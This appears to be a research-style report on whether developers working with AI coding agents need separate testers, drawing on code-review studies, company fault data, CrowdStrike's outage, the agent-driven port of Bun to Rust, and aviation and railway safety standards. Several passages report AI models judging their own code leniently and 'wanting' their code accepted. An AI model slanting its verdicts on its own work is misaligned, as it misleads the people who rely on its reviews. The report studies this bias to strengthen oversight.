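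Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, first asked what a person needs to see to catch a fault. They collected 191 faults from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 203 from Claude Opus 4.7 on difficult Python tasks, and translated each program into structured English. Two programmers judged that a reader who didn't know Python could recognise more than 80 percent of the faults from the translation. Between 44 and 47 percent of those recognisable faults came from gaps in the request. For example, a program might silently return a substitute value where the user expected an error message.

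The researchers then built a tool that highlights suspicious lines of the translation and asks the user about them. In large trials, the tool raised the share of correct programs from 29–73 percent to 65–94 percent, depending on the model and tasks. But the user in those trials was a language model that had the correct solution. A real user may not know the answer, or may not have thought about the question before.

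Eight real people also tried the tool, four experienced programmers and four with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that the initial code had failed, using this tool and three alternatives, so each tool had only 16 results. The new tool slowed people down on short programs. On longer ones, people using it produced more correct programs than with the faster tools and took less time than with tools of similar accuracy. They also reported the most confidence in code they had checked with it, but average confidence doesn't show whether the people who felt sure were the ones whose programs worked. Because every program started out faulty, the study also could not measure how often people mistakenly changed code that was already right.

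Users are also likely to have trouble staying attentive. With GPT-5.4, the tool asked about 9 questions on an ordinary task and 86 on a task from quantitative finance. Only 55 percent of the finance questions led to a change in the code. Someone who answers that many questions, when so many change nothing, may start to agree with whatever the tool suggests.

Passing tests could similarly make a reader less careful. Chong and colleagues' results show how serious that would be, but not how often it happens. Farrag's replication cites two studies that tested this in AI models. In one, telling two AI judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts. In the other, five of six AI reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches when they saw official test results. Neither study is a good guide to how human developers respond to passing tests.

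### Reading code that somebody else typed

The best argument for letting one person direct a coding agent and review its work is that this person did not type the code. Programmers who check their own functions remember what each line was supposed to do, and may see that instead of what the line does. A developer who opens an agent's function for the first time has no such memory and so, on this view, can review it like code written by someone else.

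The developer may also know something a separate tester does not. Nearly half of the recognisable faults in Yuan and colleagues' collection came from gaps in the request, and a tester who receives only the written request lacks the same information. The person who made the request may know at once that a missing value should cause an error. Farrag's design reviewers had a similar advantage when they could read the conversation.

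How much this helps depends on who made the mistake. A careful reading of the function could expose the fault if the developer understood the delivery rule and the agent wrongly wrote `>=`. But if the developer misread the rule and asked for free delivery "from 50 euros", the function will look right to them even on a fresh reading. The developer has also usually read the agent's plan, summary and test report before looking at the code, and so has already seen the agent's explanation of why the code is correct.

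The studies of people described here do not test the argument. The inspectors in Chong and colleagues' study and the volunteers in Szych and Schwerk's had neither written the code nor asked for it, and Yuan and colleagues had no group that checked code it had written by hand. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards work they had really produced, which is at least compatible with the idea that typing matters. But this finding does not show how a person would judge work after giving the instructions and watching it appear.

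A direct experiment would have three groups review a program with the same faults. The first group would ask an agent for the program and receive a prepared faulty version, as if the agent had just written it. The second would receive the same program, presented as a stranger's work. The third would type it in from a detailed design that contains the same faults, so that they had produced the code without choosing the mistakes. Half of each group would also see a report of passing tests. The experimenter would record the faults each person found, the time they took, and how sure they were that none remained. If the first group did as well as the second, directing an agent would do little to impair a person's review of the code. If it did no better than the third, people who direct an agent would have no advantage in reviewing the code over people who had typed it themselves.

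## Field evidence from software companies

At ordinary software companies, specialist testers find faults, but so do developers, managers, salespeople and customers. Company records can show who reported a fault and whether anyone fixed it. They rarely show what a separate tester adds, because companies don't build the same product twice, once with testers and once without. Two detailed cases reveal more. At CrowdStrike, a fault passed several checks because none of them tested a particular assumption. At Bun, an existing test suite allowed one engineer and a large group of AI agents to rewrite about half a million lines of code.

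### Who reports faults, and whose reports lead to a fix

Mäntylä, Itkonen and Iivonen (2012), in *Who Tested My Software?*, studied three successful medium-sized companies that sold specialised software to engineering firms. They interviewed managers and people who tested the software, and analysed the faults each company recorded in 2008. Company A had a group of specialist testers. Company B had considered hiring testers but decided against it because it thought knowing the product and its customers mattered more. Company C had no specialist testers on staff but had hired two outside consultants for a few months.

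In all three companies, people in many jobs reported faults. Company A's testers reported the most per person, but as a group they reported only slightly more than the next group, which included the engineers who set up the product for customers. Salespeople and consultants found many faults while preparing to demonstrate a new release, often too late for developers to fix them. Company C tried to find such faults earlier by having colleagues who represented the customer demonstrate the unfinished product to its developers.

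Reports by specialist testers were the least likely to lead to a fix.

| Company | Testers' reports that led to a fix (%) | Developers' reports that led to a fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a testing group | 58 | 78 |
| B, without testers | | 82 |
| C, with two hired consultants | 36 | 57 |

Managers told the researchers that specialist testers report large numbers of faults, not all of which matter much to users. Mäntylä and colleagues therefore hypothesise that testers are more likely than others to report faults that have minor effects or that users would seldom trigger. This could be a side effect of trying to break the program, which experiments on positive test bias encourage. For example, a tester might enter the word "fifty" as an order total in a shop's program, and the shop may reasonably decide that no customer will do this.

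But a fix rate measures which faults a company chose to fix, and a company can ignore a serious one. Influence clearly mattered in these companies. Some managers gave faults in their own products a higher priority to win resources, and Company A's chief executive could demand an immediate fix for any fault that was holding up an invoice. Organisational distance may matter as well. The researchers cite an earlier study by Guo and colleagues, which found that reported faults were fixed less often the further the reporter was, within the organisation, from the person first assigned the fault. If that is generally true, the managerial independence that IEEE recommends has a drawback, because faults reported by testers in a separate organisation would be less likely to be fixed.

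Part of the developers' advantage comes from fixing faults they reported themselves. The developer who reported a fault also fixed it in 25 percent of cases at Company B and 21 percent at Company C. The records also leave out most of the faults that developers found and fixed while still writing the code. So the records can't show how many of its own faults a development team catches, and that number is needed to decide whether to add a tester.

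Company B also had an unusual arrangement in which developers wrote the system tests for their own features but somebody else had to run them, preferably a person who dealt with customers. In the shop, that person would see free delivery at 50 euros, as the developer had predicted in the test, and record a pass unless they knew the delivery rule well enough to question the prediction.

### A second tester or a second technique

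Mäntylä and Itkonen also ran the experiment in *More Testers* (2012), in which several hurried testers outperformed one unhurried tester. The participants were 130 students, not company staff.

The same paper uses data from an older experiment by Wood and colleagues to separate the benefit of a second person from the benefit of a second testing technique.

| Who tested | Faults found (%) |
|---|---|
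| One tester | 56.5 |
| Two testers using the same technique | 72.1 |
| Two testers using different techniques | 74.8 |
| Any two testers, on average | 73.0 |

Adding a second person who used the same technique raised detection by almost 16 percentage points, and having that person use a different technique added less than 3 more. Mixed pairs had a similarly small advantage over pairs of checkers in the larger sample from the railway-signalling experiment. The pairs still found 73 percent of faults, well short of the about 81 percent (1 − 0.435²) expected if two testers missed faults independently.

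Splitting a fixed number of hours between two people doesn't always find more faults. Mäntylä and Itkonen also cite inspection data from Biffl and Halling, in which one inspector reading for four hours found 18 percent of the faults and two inspectors reading for two hours each found 16 percent. When the material takes a long time to understand, two people may each spend most of their time learning it.

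### The case for developers who own their tests

Many software companies have moved away from separate testing, and not just to save money. DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, is a research programme, now part of Google, that studies how companies build and release software. It recommends that developers write and maintain the automated tests themselves, and argues that this improves performance for several reasons:

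- Developers can get results within ten minutes, while they still remember the change, instead of waiting days for another department.
- A change to the code often requires a change to the tests. If another group owns the tests, they stay broken until that group repairs them.
- Developers who never test their code don't learn to write code that is easy to test.
- Developers with a separate testing department may stop feeling responsible for quality, as ISTQB also warns.

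DORA recommends that testers help developers write the automated tests and that they explore the program by hand, because they understand how people use it.

Fast releases strengthen the argument. If a company can withdraw a bad change within minutes, most faults that reach customers do little harm, and delaying every good change by a week to catch a few bad ones may do more harm than good. This reasoning applies much better to a shop's website than to a spacecraft. It also depends on somebody noticing the fault. The shop would know at once if its delivery function crashed, but a function that wrongly gives free delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros produces no error message and no complaints.

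The main evidence for developer-owned tests comes from surveys. Hall's *Do your developers write tests?* quotes the result from *Accelerate*, a book by three of the surveys' authors. Companies had better "IT performance" where developers mainly created and maintained the acceptance tests, which check whether a feature meets the business's requirements. Where a quality assurance department or an outside company mainly created and maintained them, the tests had no correlation with IT performance.

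Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which analysed more than 9,200 responses, defined IT performance mostly by speed: how often a company releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, and how quickly the company recovers from a failure. The researchers had intended to include the share of changes that fail, the measure closest to fault detection, but dropped it because it did not correlate significantly with the other three. They also found no specific practice that correlated strongly with it.

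A separate test team could catch many faults and still have no correlation with a score of this kind, or a negative one if testing delayed releases. The lack of correlation also doesn't mean that separately owned tests made anything worse. The direction of cause is uncertain too, because a company with clean, modern code can easily ask its developers to test it and can also release it quickly, while a company with a tangled old system may hire testers because its developers can't keep up.

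In the same survey, companies that required approval from outside the technical team, for example from a change board, released more slowly than other companies, and their changes failed about as often. But a board that approves releases doesn't necessarily test anything, so this is weak evidence about separate testers.

The survey respondents were not a random sample, and only 1.3 percent worked in quality assurance, so the results mostly reflect how developers and system administrators saw their companies. Puppet Labs sold software for automating this kind of work, and one of the contributors had co-written a book recommending the practices that did well in the survey. The results could still be correct, but these interests are a reason to want independent evidence.

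Some practitioners believe that developer-owned tests also reduce faults. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) quotes one at the company Brightsquid, who expects carefully maintained tests, owned "by developers, not by separate testers", to predict quality. The paper presents this as one person's reading of the results and recommends more research on how testing affects them.

### Microsoft's merger of testers and developers

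*How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, written by a former Microsoft engineer for The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that Microsoft teams commonly had one test engineer for every two developers until about 2014. The engineer's team, which built Skype for the Xbox One, had 12 developers and six test engineers in 2012, and the test engineers were responsible for all the testing. Developers and testers reported to separate managers (Dice, 2014), so the testers had some managerial independence within the company.

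In July 2014, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella told Bloomberg that for cloud software it made more sense to have developers test and fix bugs than to use a separate team, according to Scrum Inc. The company announced large layoffs the same month. Most of the jobs cut were at Nokia's former phone business, but Dice, citing Business Insider, reports that test engineers were also among the hardest hit, particularly in the Windows division.

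An engineer who had changed roles describes the result in Microsoft's *Not a tester any more*. The engineer stopped writing tests for other people's code and signing off on it, and instead sat with the team's customer, solving problems within hours rather than days or weeks. Leadership in Tech's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance* (2023), which summarizes the Pragmatic Engineer's article, lists better code, faster fixes and happier engineers among the merger's benefits.

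These accounts are plausible, but they describe experiences and contain no counts of faults before and after. Even with counts, the comparison would be difficult because at about the same time Microsoft was moving to cloud services, releasing more often and collecting more data on how its programs behaved. Better data alone could raise the number of known faults even as the software improved. Faster fixes are also compatible with more faults reaching customers, because an engineer who solves a customer's problem in an hour is fixing a fault that testing missed.

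After the merger, a Microsoft developer who tested their own feature could still have another developer review it, and the reviewer might read the requirement differently. Someone who works alone with a coding agent has no such colleague, so even firm evidence that the merger worked would not show that one person can safely do everything.

### Code written by AI in companies

In April 2025, Nadella said that "maybe 20, 30% of the code" in some of Microsoft's projects was probably written by software (Fortune, 2025). This was a rough, early estimate from a company that sells AI coding tools, and it predates the agents that companies use now. It also combines product code with tests. The share of changes in which the same AI system wrote both would be more useful for studying error detection.

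DORA has also surveyed the effects of AI. According to the encyclopedia article *DevOps Research and Assessment*, one of its reports linked AI adoption to better flow, productivity and job satisfaction, but also to "reductions to software delivery performance" and less time spent on valuable work. This could happen if developers finish code faster but the work is then delayed in review, testing and repair. Delivery performance covers both speed and failures, so a lower score could mean slower releases, more failures or both. It cannot show whether AI-written tests let more faults through, as they did in the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues.

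Individual cases can show how a fault got past particular checks, which survey averages can't.

### CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024

On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs deep inside Windows, crashed Windows computers around the world. The case shows how several checks can miss the same fault because they all leave one assumption untested. It does not concern AI-written code.

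The program on each computer, called the sensor, receives small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. Each rule has a fixed number of fields, and the sensor compares each field with a value from the computer it protects. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definitions file listed 21 fields for one new type of rule, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. A field can contain a wildcard, which accepts anything. As long as the last field held a wildcard, the sensor did not try to read the missing value.

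CrowdStrike introduced the new type of rule in February 2024. The fault then survived for five months.

| Check or event | Did the sensor's code run? | Did the 21st field need a value? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests (12 cases) | Yes | No, it held a wildcard |
| Stress test | Yes | No, it accepted any value |
| First few updates sent to customers | Yes | No, it held a wildcard |
| Validator's check of the July 19 rules | No | Yes, and the validator assumed it would get one |
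| July 19 update on customers' computers | Yes | Yes |

On July 19, a new rule required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed.

The validator, a program that checks new rules before release, compared the new rule with the definitions file without running the code. The rule matched the file, but the check depended on the sensor following the same file, which it did not. The tests did run the sensor and could have exposed the mismatch, but someone had chosen the test data by hand and put a wildcard in the last field every time, so that field was never used. Both methods missed the fault, even though they were quite different. Boeing's tests of Starliner had a similar gap between mission segments.

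CrowdStrike had selected the 12 test cases to represent ordinary use, so they mostly confirmed that the feature worked, like the confirming tests in the laboratory experiments. A separate tester would have caught the fault by reading the definitions file and trying a specific value in each of the 21 fields, but not by running the same 12 cases or writing new ones with the same wildcard.

Most of CrowdStrike's corrections changed what it checks rather than who does the checking. Its build tools now count the values that the sensor supplies, its tests must use a specific value in every field, and it tests each new rule before release instead of relying on its test of the first rule of that type. The sensor now checks the length of its list before reading from it. A single developer could have written any of these mechanical checks. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's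 code and began an independent review of its whole quality process, so it evidently did not think mechanical checks were enough.

Another correction was to release new rules in stages, to a few computers first. Staged release limits how many customers a fault reaches, though it doesn't find the fault before release. This is close to what advocates of fast releases recommend. The outage also shows a limit of quick recovery, because the sensor loads early when a computer starts, so an affected machine could crash again before it received a fix. About 99 percent of sensors were back online on July 29, ten days after the outage.

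CrowdStrike wrote this account of its own failure and had an interest in presenting the cause as narrow and already fixed. But the account is detailed, and in it the company admits to basic omissions, such as never testing the last field, that it is unlikely to have invented.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate it from Zig to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. At list prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

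Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, so the account also advertises the employer's product. It is still useful because it reports what went wrong as well as what worked.

One person directed the whole port, wrote the instructions for the agents that reviewed it, and decided when to merge it, so there was no managerial or financial independence by IEEE's definition. Unlike most merged workflows, however, the port had a large set of tests that existed before the new code did. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons.

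The agents could not have copied these expected results from faulty Rust code, because the results existed before that code did. Some of the results may only record what the Zig version did. This suits a translation, since the new program should mostly reproduce the old one's behaviour, but it would be a weakness in a test of new software.

Sumner reports that the team did not skip or delete any tests, that every test passed on all six platforms before the merge, and that Sumner personally confirmed the tests were running. Some test failures did not indicate a fault. One test expected Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the Zig version ran out of memory for nested calls at that depth. The Rust version used less of this memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed because the program had improved.

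Before testing, at least two other agents reviewed each agent's code in separate contexts, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. Sumner's reason is that a model that has written code "wants the code to get accepted". Khullar and colleagues found this kind of bias when models rated their own patches. The reviewing agents caught some subtle faults. In one case, code that had compiled without errors would have released a piece of memory while another component was still using it, then released it again.

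Review still missed many errors that the tests caught. Two reviewers had read every line of the code, but 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed when the full suite first ran on Bun's build servers. Two days later, 23 still failed. The number of faults was probably much smaller than 972, since one fault can break many tests. The reviewers were also not allowed to compile the code during the translation. Even so, review in fresh contexts would not have produced a working program without the tests.

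The tests also missed some errors. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, where something that worked in the Zig version broke in the Rust one. All have since been corrected. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs an operation placed inside a certain kind of internal check, but Rust removes the equivalent check, along with the operation, from the version released to users. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while its developer edits it stopped working in some cases, but only in that version.

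A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line is unlikely to notice this, because the lines match. The writer and the reviewers were also copies of the same model, so they may well have made the same mistake. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects reached the new limit, although the tests had not.

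The old program also had faults that the suite had not caught. By July, the new version had fixed 128 faults that were still present in the last Zig release. Including the 19 regressions, more than a million comparisons had presumably missed at least 147 faults. A large test suite is good evidence only about the situations its authors thought of.

After the merge, the team added fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and configuration files. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed corrections, which people reviewed. Fuzzing can detect a crash without an expected value, so it can find faults that neither the agents nor the test writers had imagined. It would not have found the delivery-fee fault, because a wrong fee doesn't cause a crash.

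The port soon reached users through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which has included the Rust version of Bun since June 17. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching the program file of an installed copy for Bun's version number. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change. This is encouraging, but Claude Code is one program and uses only some of Bun's features. The new version was also available to the public only as a preview when Sumner published the count of 19.

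The test suite is the hardest part of this case for a developer starting a new product to copy. Bun's team built it over years as users reported problems, and a translation could reuse nearly all of it. A new delivery function has no earlier version to match, so somebody has to decide what a 50-euro order should cost.

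## What safety standards require and how AI tools fit them

CrowdStrike and the developers of Bun could choose who checked their software. Companies that build software for aircraft, trains or industrial plants have to meet safety standards, most of which require someone other than the developer to check the work. The standards describe this checker as a person, a department or an organisation. An engineer working alone with a coding agent therefore doesn't meet them at the higher levels of danger, but it is less clear how they apply to two engineers who use the same agent.

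### Who must be separate from whom

Most of the standards grade software by the harm it could do, but their scales run in different directions. In DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, Level A covers the most dangerous software and Level E covers software with no safety effect. In ISO 26262, for cars, the levels run from A for the least dangerous to D for the most dangerous. IEC 61508, for industrial systems, and EN 50716, for railways, use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest. The railway standard adds a "Basic Integrity" level below SIL 1.

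| Standard | Who must be separate | Where it applies | Kind of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | Whoever verifies an item, from whoever developed it | Many checks at Level A, fewer at Level B | Another person |
| EN 50716 (railways) | Verifier and validator, from the developers | All levels | Another person; the validator must also be outside the developers' chain of command |
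| | Tester, from the developers of the same component | SIL 1 to 4 | Another person |
| IEC 61508 (industry) | Safety assessor, from the project | SIL 1 to 4 | A person at SIL 1, a person or department at SIL 2, a department or organisation at SIL 3, an organisation at SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Safety assessor, from those who did the work | Recommended at level B, required at C and D | A person at B, another team at C, another department at D |
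| NASA's rules | Verification team, from the developers | The costliest and riskiest projects | Another organisation |

DO-178C demands less independence than its reputation suggests. It requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives for Level A software and for 18 objectives at Level B. At Levels C and D, independence applies only to quality assurance, which checks that the team followed its own plans. A developer's immediate colleague can provide the independence required in verification, which falls far short of the technical, managerial and financial independence that IEEE describes. One DO-178C rule bears directly on AI. Where independence is required, the person who writes code from the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to be coded directly, should not also write the test cases for those requirements.

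The railway standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), separates roles to make people in different roles less likely to share "the same misconceptions" and to protect those who judge safety from pressure by colleagues, managers or commercial interests. It also gives the validator a formal say, which testers often lack, in whether to release the software. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator must not report to the project manager.

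One person may hold several roles unless a rule forbids it, so the rules imply a minimum team size. At Basic Integrity, the minimum is two people, because the developer may also be the tester. From SIL 1 upwards, the minimum is four: a developer, a verifier who also tests, a validator who reviews those tests, and an assessor from outside the project team. One engineer with an agent is therefore one person short even at the lowest level. The tester does not have to be a specialist. Two developers may test each other's components, and a developer's own tests can count as evidence if the verifier or validator accepts them and records why.

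IEC 61508's graded table applies to the assessor, who judges whether the system is safe enough, and not to everyone who runs a test. At the middle levels the table offers two options, and the choice depends on the organisation and other factors, according to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from the supplier Yokogawa. Omron, another supplier, cites a note in the standard that allows an "independent organisation" to be part of the same company if the assessors have separate management and resources. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, is less strict because, according to ABB, it does not tie the assessor's independence to the SIL or to the consequences of a failure.

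NASA decides whether a whole project needs independent verification based on its cost as well as its danger. Verification is compulsory for human spaceflight, projects costing more than a billion dollars, and projects carrying significant radioactive material. It is also compulsory for some cheaper projects with important payloads, and senior managers can add others. The verifiers must not belong to a company associated with the developer. A project that qualifies but receives no central funding must pay for the work itself or obtain a waiver.

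### Why a tool that writes code carries a heavier burden

Engineers on safety projects have long used tools to write and check code. The standards control the use of these tools through tool qualification, in which a project gathers evidence that a tool is dependable enough for a particular use. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the usual way.

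A tool that writes code can put a fault into the product, while a tool that checks code can only miss an existing fault. Suppose a code generator writes 1,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a separate checking tool misses one fault in ten. One faulty function gets through. If the checking tool missed half of the faults, five faulty functions would get through, all of them written by the generator.

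The aviation rules reflect this difference. DO-330, the companion document on tools, has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. For Level A software, they apply as follows.

| What the tool does | Level required |
|---|---|
| Writes code that flies on the aircraft | TQL-1 |
| Checks the software, and the project drops some other step because of the result | TQL-4 |
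| Checks the software, and the project drops nothing else | TQL-5 |

The lighter requirements for checking tools assume that the writer and the checker make mistakes independently. If one AI system does both jobs and misreads a requirement both times, its check might miss all ten faulty functions in the example. Under DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aircraft standard, a tool that did both jobs had to meet the stricter requirements for writing code unless the developer could show that its writing and checking parts were partitioned from each other. That condition is hard to apply to a language model, which uses the same trained parameters to write functions and tests.

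CENELEC divides tools in much the same way. A text editor is in class T1, because it generates nothing that ends up in the running program. A test coverage tool is in T2, because it can overlook a fault but cannot directly create one. A compiler is in T3, because it produces the code that the machine runs. An agent that only writes tests seems to belong in T2. An agent that also edits the program until its tests pass belongs in T3, because a wrong test can lead it to break correct code.

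For a T3 tool on SIL 1 to 4 software, the project must show that the output is correct or that something will detect failures in it. CENELEC accepts several kinds of evidence, including a record of successful use, formal validation of the tool and comparison with a different tool. If one tool checks another's output, the checking tool should work on different principles. A second copy of the same language model clearly does not, and it is doubtful whether a model from another company does. A program that mechanically applies fixed rules to the code is much more likely to qualify.

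Two other requirements would be difficult to meet with coding agents. The tool must have a specification or manual that clearly defines its behaviour, but the same agent can give different answers to the same request. The project must also justify each new version of the tool before using it, and an agent's supplier may replace the underlying model every few months.

CENELEC also allows a simpler route when a tool replaces manual work. The project can check the tool's output through the same steps it would use for a person's work. An engineer can therefore treat an agent's code as a draft and send it through the ordinary reviews and tests. The project then doesn't have to prove anything about the agent, but it still has to do all the human checking that the agent might have saved.

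### One engineer and one agent at Level A

Suppose an engineer is writing software that limits how far an airliner's rudder can move. The requirement is "At 250 knots and above, limit the rudder to 5 degrees." The engineer gives it to a coding agent, which writes `speed > 250` and then, in the same session, a test that expects no limit at exactly 250 knots. Every test passes, and the engineer reads the code and approves it.

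| What DO-178C requires at Level A | Position of the engineer and the agent |
|---|---|
| Tests based on the requirements | Can be met, if each test follows from a requirement and not from the code |
| Tests that show each condition in a decision can affect its outcome | Can be met, because the agent can add tests until a coverage tool reports success |
| Test cases for the low-level requirements written by someone other than the programmer | Not met |
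| Code, test procedures, results and coverage checked by someone other than their developer | Not met |
| A qualified tool, if a tool's unverified output replaces one of these checks | Not met, because nobody has qualified the agent |

DO-178C defines independence in terms of "the developer", but it was published in 2011, before anyone could delegate a whole function to an agent, and it leaves open whether the agent or the engineer who directed it is the developer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the better answer in its roadmap for AI safety, which advises the industry to "Treat AI as a tool, not a human" and to assign responsibility clearly. On that view, the engineer is the developer, just as a programmer is still the developer of code that a compiler has translated, so the engineer's own review of the agent's code is not independent.

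By the same principle, the agent does not count as a second person checking the engineer. DO-178C allows a tool to stand in for a human verifier, but the qualification rules then apply. The agent also cannot fill one of the railway roles by itself, because CENELEC defines the holder of a role as a person, group or organisation and requires the project to record the names and competence of the people assigned.

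The case is harder to judge when a second engineer joins. The first engineer uses the agent to write the rudder function. The second opens a fresh session of the same model, supplies only the requirement and asks for tests. Different people are now responsible for the code and the tests, which appears to satisfy the wording of DO-178C. It also satisfies the purpose if the second engineer works out the limit at 250 knots before reading the agent's tests. But if the second engineer only skims the tests and signs them off, the code and the expected values may both come from the same model's misreading. A railway assessor could object on the basis of the CENELEC text, which states that roles are separate so that people do not share misconceptions.

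Qualifying the agent would remove the need for some of these human checks, but it would be very difficult. TQL-1 requires a tool to be developed with much the same rigour as flight software, and its developers must be able to trace requirements through to the finished tool. A language model learns its behaviour from data, so no part of it corresponds to a requirement such as "translate 'and above' as `>=`". Seres (2025) writes in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* that a project must either trace and review the AI's output or qualify the tool under DO-330, which is "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres works for a company that offers AI for this kind of work, so this admission goes against the company's interest in one respect, but the company also benefits if customers accept that reviewed output needs no qualification.

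### Regulators' positions in 2025 and 2026

In a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that AI tools may not need qualification if their output is "fully and independently verified". Under the proposal, an organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

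This is close to the existing rule for ordinary tools. The paper does not mention code generation or define "fully" and "independently", so it is unclear whether a fresh session of the same model could provide independent verification, or whether a person who relies on an AI summary has fully verified anything. It does warn that people may trust AI output too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

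Much of the other recent work concerns AI that runs inside a product, such as a system that assists pilots, rather than AI that helps write conventional software. The two are easy to confuse in the railway standard, which lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4. The entry is in a table of techniques for designing the software's architecture, and its explanation concerns programs that learn their behaviour from training data. A conventional braking program contains no machine learning, even if an agent helped write it. Even where the "not recommended" entry does apply, a project may use AI inside the product if it records its reasons.

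The standard's committee is drafting an amendment because too many readers misunderstood the entry. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from Estonia's standards body, describes the planned changes as broadly editorial. They would clarify that the table does not strictly apply to support tools and add guidance on using AI in those tools. The committee is not changing the technical requirements themselves, partly because it considers AI standards immature.

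| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | Proposed specifications | Trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Issue 03, June 2026 | Draft guidance | More kinds of AI and more advanced automation |
| EASA's discussion paper, September 2026 | Not binding | Includes when AI tools need qualification |
| Amendment to EN 50716, 2026 | Draft | Clarifies how the AI entry applies to tools |
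| ISO 22440 | Draft in June 2026 | AI and functional safety, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Planned for the end of 2026 | AI in aviation products |

The last two entries come from ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. ISO 22440 may matter most for coding agents, because its appendix addresses AI tools directly and it isn't limited to one industry. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the rulemaking. EASA's (2026) notice accompanying the Concept Paper invited comments until August 12, 2026.

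For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies largely on guidance. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) says that validating one's own work is extremely difficult and that independent evaluation is better, especially for higher risks. The evaluators can be an outside firm or employees who took no part in the design. In September 2025, the FDA finalised guidance on computer software assurance, which tells manufacturers to match their testing to the risk. This guidance covers software used in production and quality systems, such as a program that controls a factory machine, but not design verification of the software inside a device. It therefore does not settle whether an AI agent may test the code in an insulin pump. Draft guidance from January 2025 addresses AI that forms part of a device.

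While the new documents remain drafts or guidance, projects that use agents have to work within the older frameworks. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* recognises one of these, DO-178C, as an acceptable means of compliance rather than a legal requirement, so a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its software is safe. In principle, a company could propose AI verification, but it would have to persuade the authority that the result was as safe as that of the established method.

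### Judgement in place of detection rates

Such an argument is harder to make because the standards don't state how many faults an independent person should catch. CENELEC gives sensible reasons for separating roles but no detection rates. Its tables rate techniques as "recommended", "highly recommended" or "mandatory", and each technique has the same rating at SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the same rating at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Diverse programming, the use of separately written versions of a program, is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, although in Knight and Leveson's experiment and its successors such versions often failed together.

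DO-178C also leaves much of its reasoning unstated. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a report for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that following the standard makes software acceptably safe. Holloway and Graydon found that the argument's warrants, the reasons a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, are difficult to discern. They also observed that the argument depends fundamentally on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If the requirement in the rudder example gives the wrong speed, software that passes every test based on it will still be unsafe.

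Engineering judgement is a reasonable basis for these rules. The people who wrote them had experience of real failures, and the few studies that compared projects with and without independent verification were too small to set a threshold for each level of danger. But the reliance on judgement helps explain why the standards differ so much. DO-178C accepts verification by another person in the same team for flight software that could kill hundreds of people, while NASA requires verification by another organisation for a billion-dollar probe with nobody on board.

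The lack of figures also makes it hard to decide what an AI system may replace. If a standard required the second check to find, say, 60 percent of the faults that remain after the developer's own tests, a company could plant faults in a program and measure whether an agent reached that rate. A requirement for "another person" sets no such rate, and it lets a company use a weak human reviewer but not an agent that finds more faults.

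## Ways to restore independence and the evidence for each

A team not bound by a safety standard can choose how far to separate testing from development. Even one person working with a coding agent can hide the code from the tester, check it by a different method, switch models, ask a colleague to write the acceptance criteria, or let someone else decide whether to release. Each measure removes a different cause of shared error, but most of them don't catch errors that come from a wrong or misread specification.

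### Tests from the specification in a fresh session

The easiest measure is to open a new session, give the tester only the written specification and the function names, and save the tests before the tester sees the code. Mistakes in the code then can't affect the expected values. They did in Konstantinou and colleagues' study, where the models caught 14 percent of faults instead of 25.

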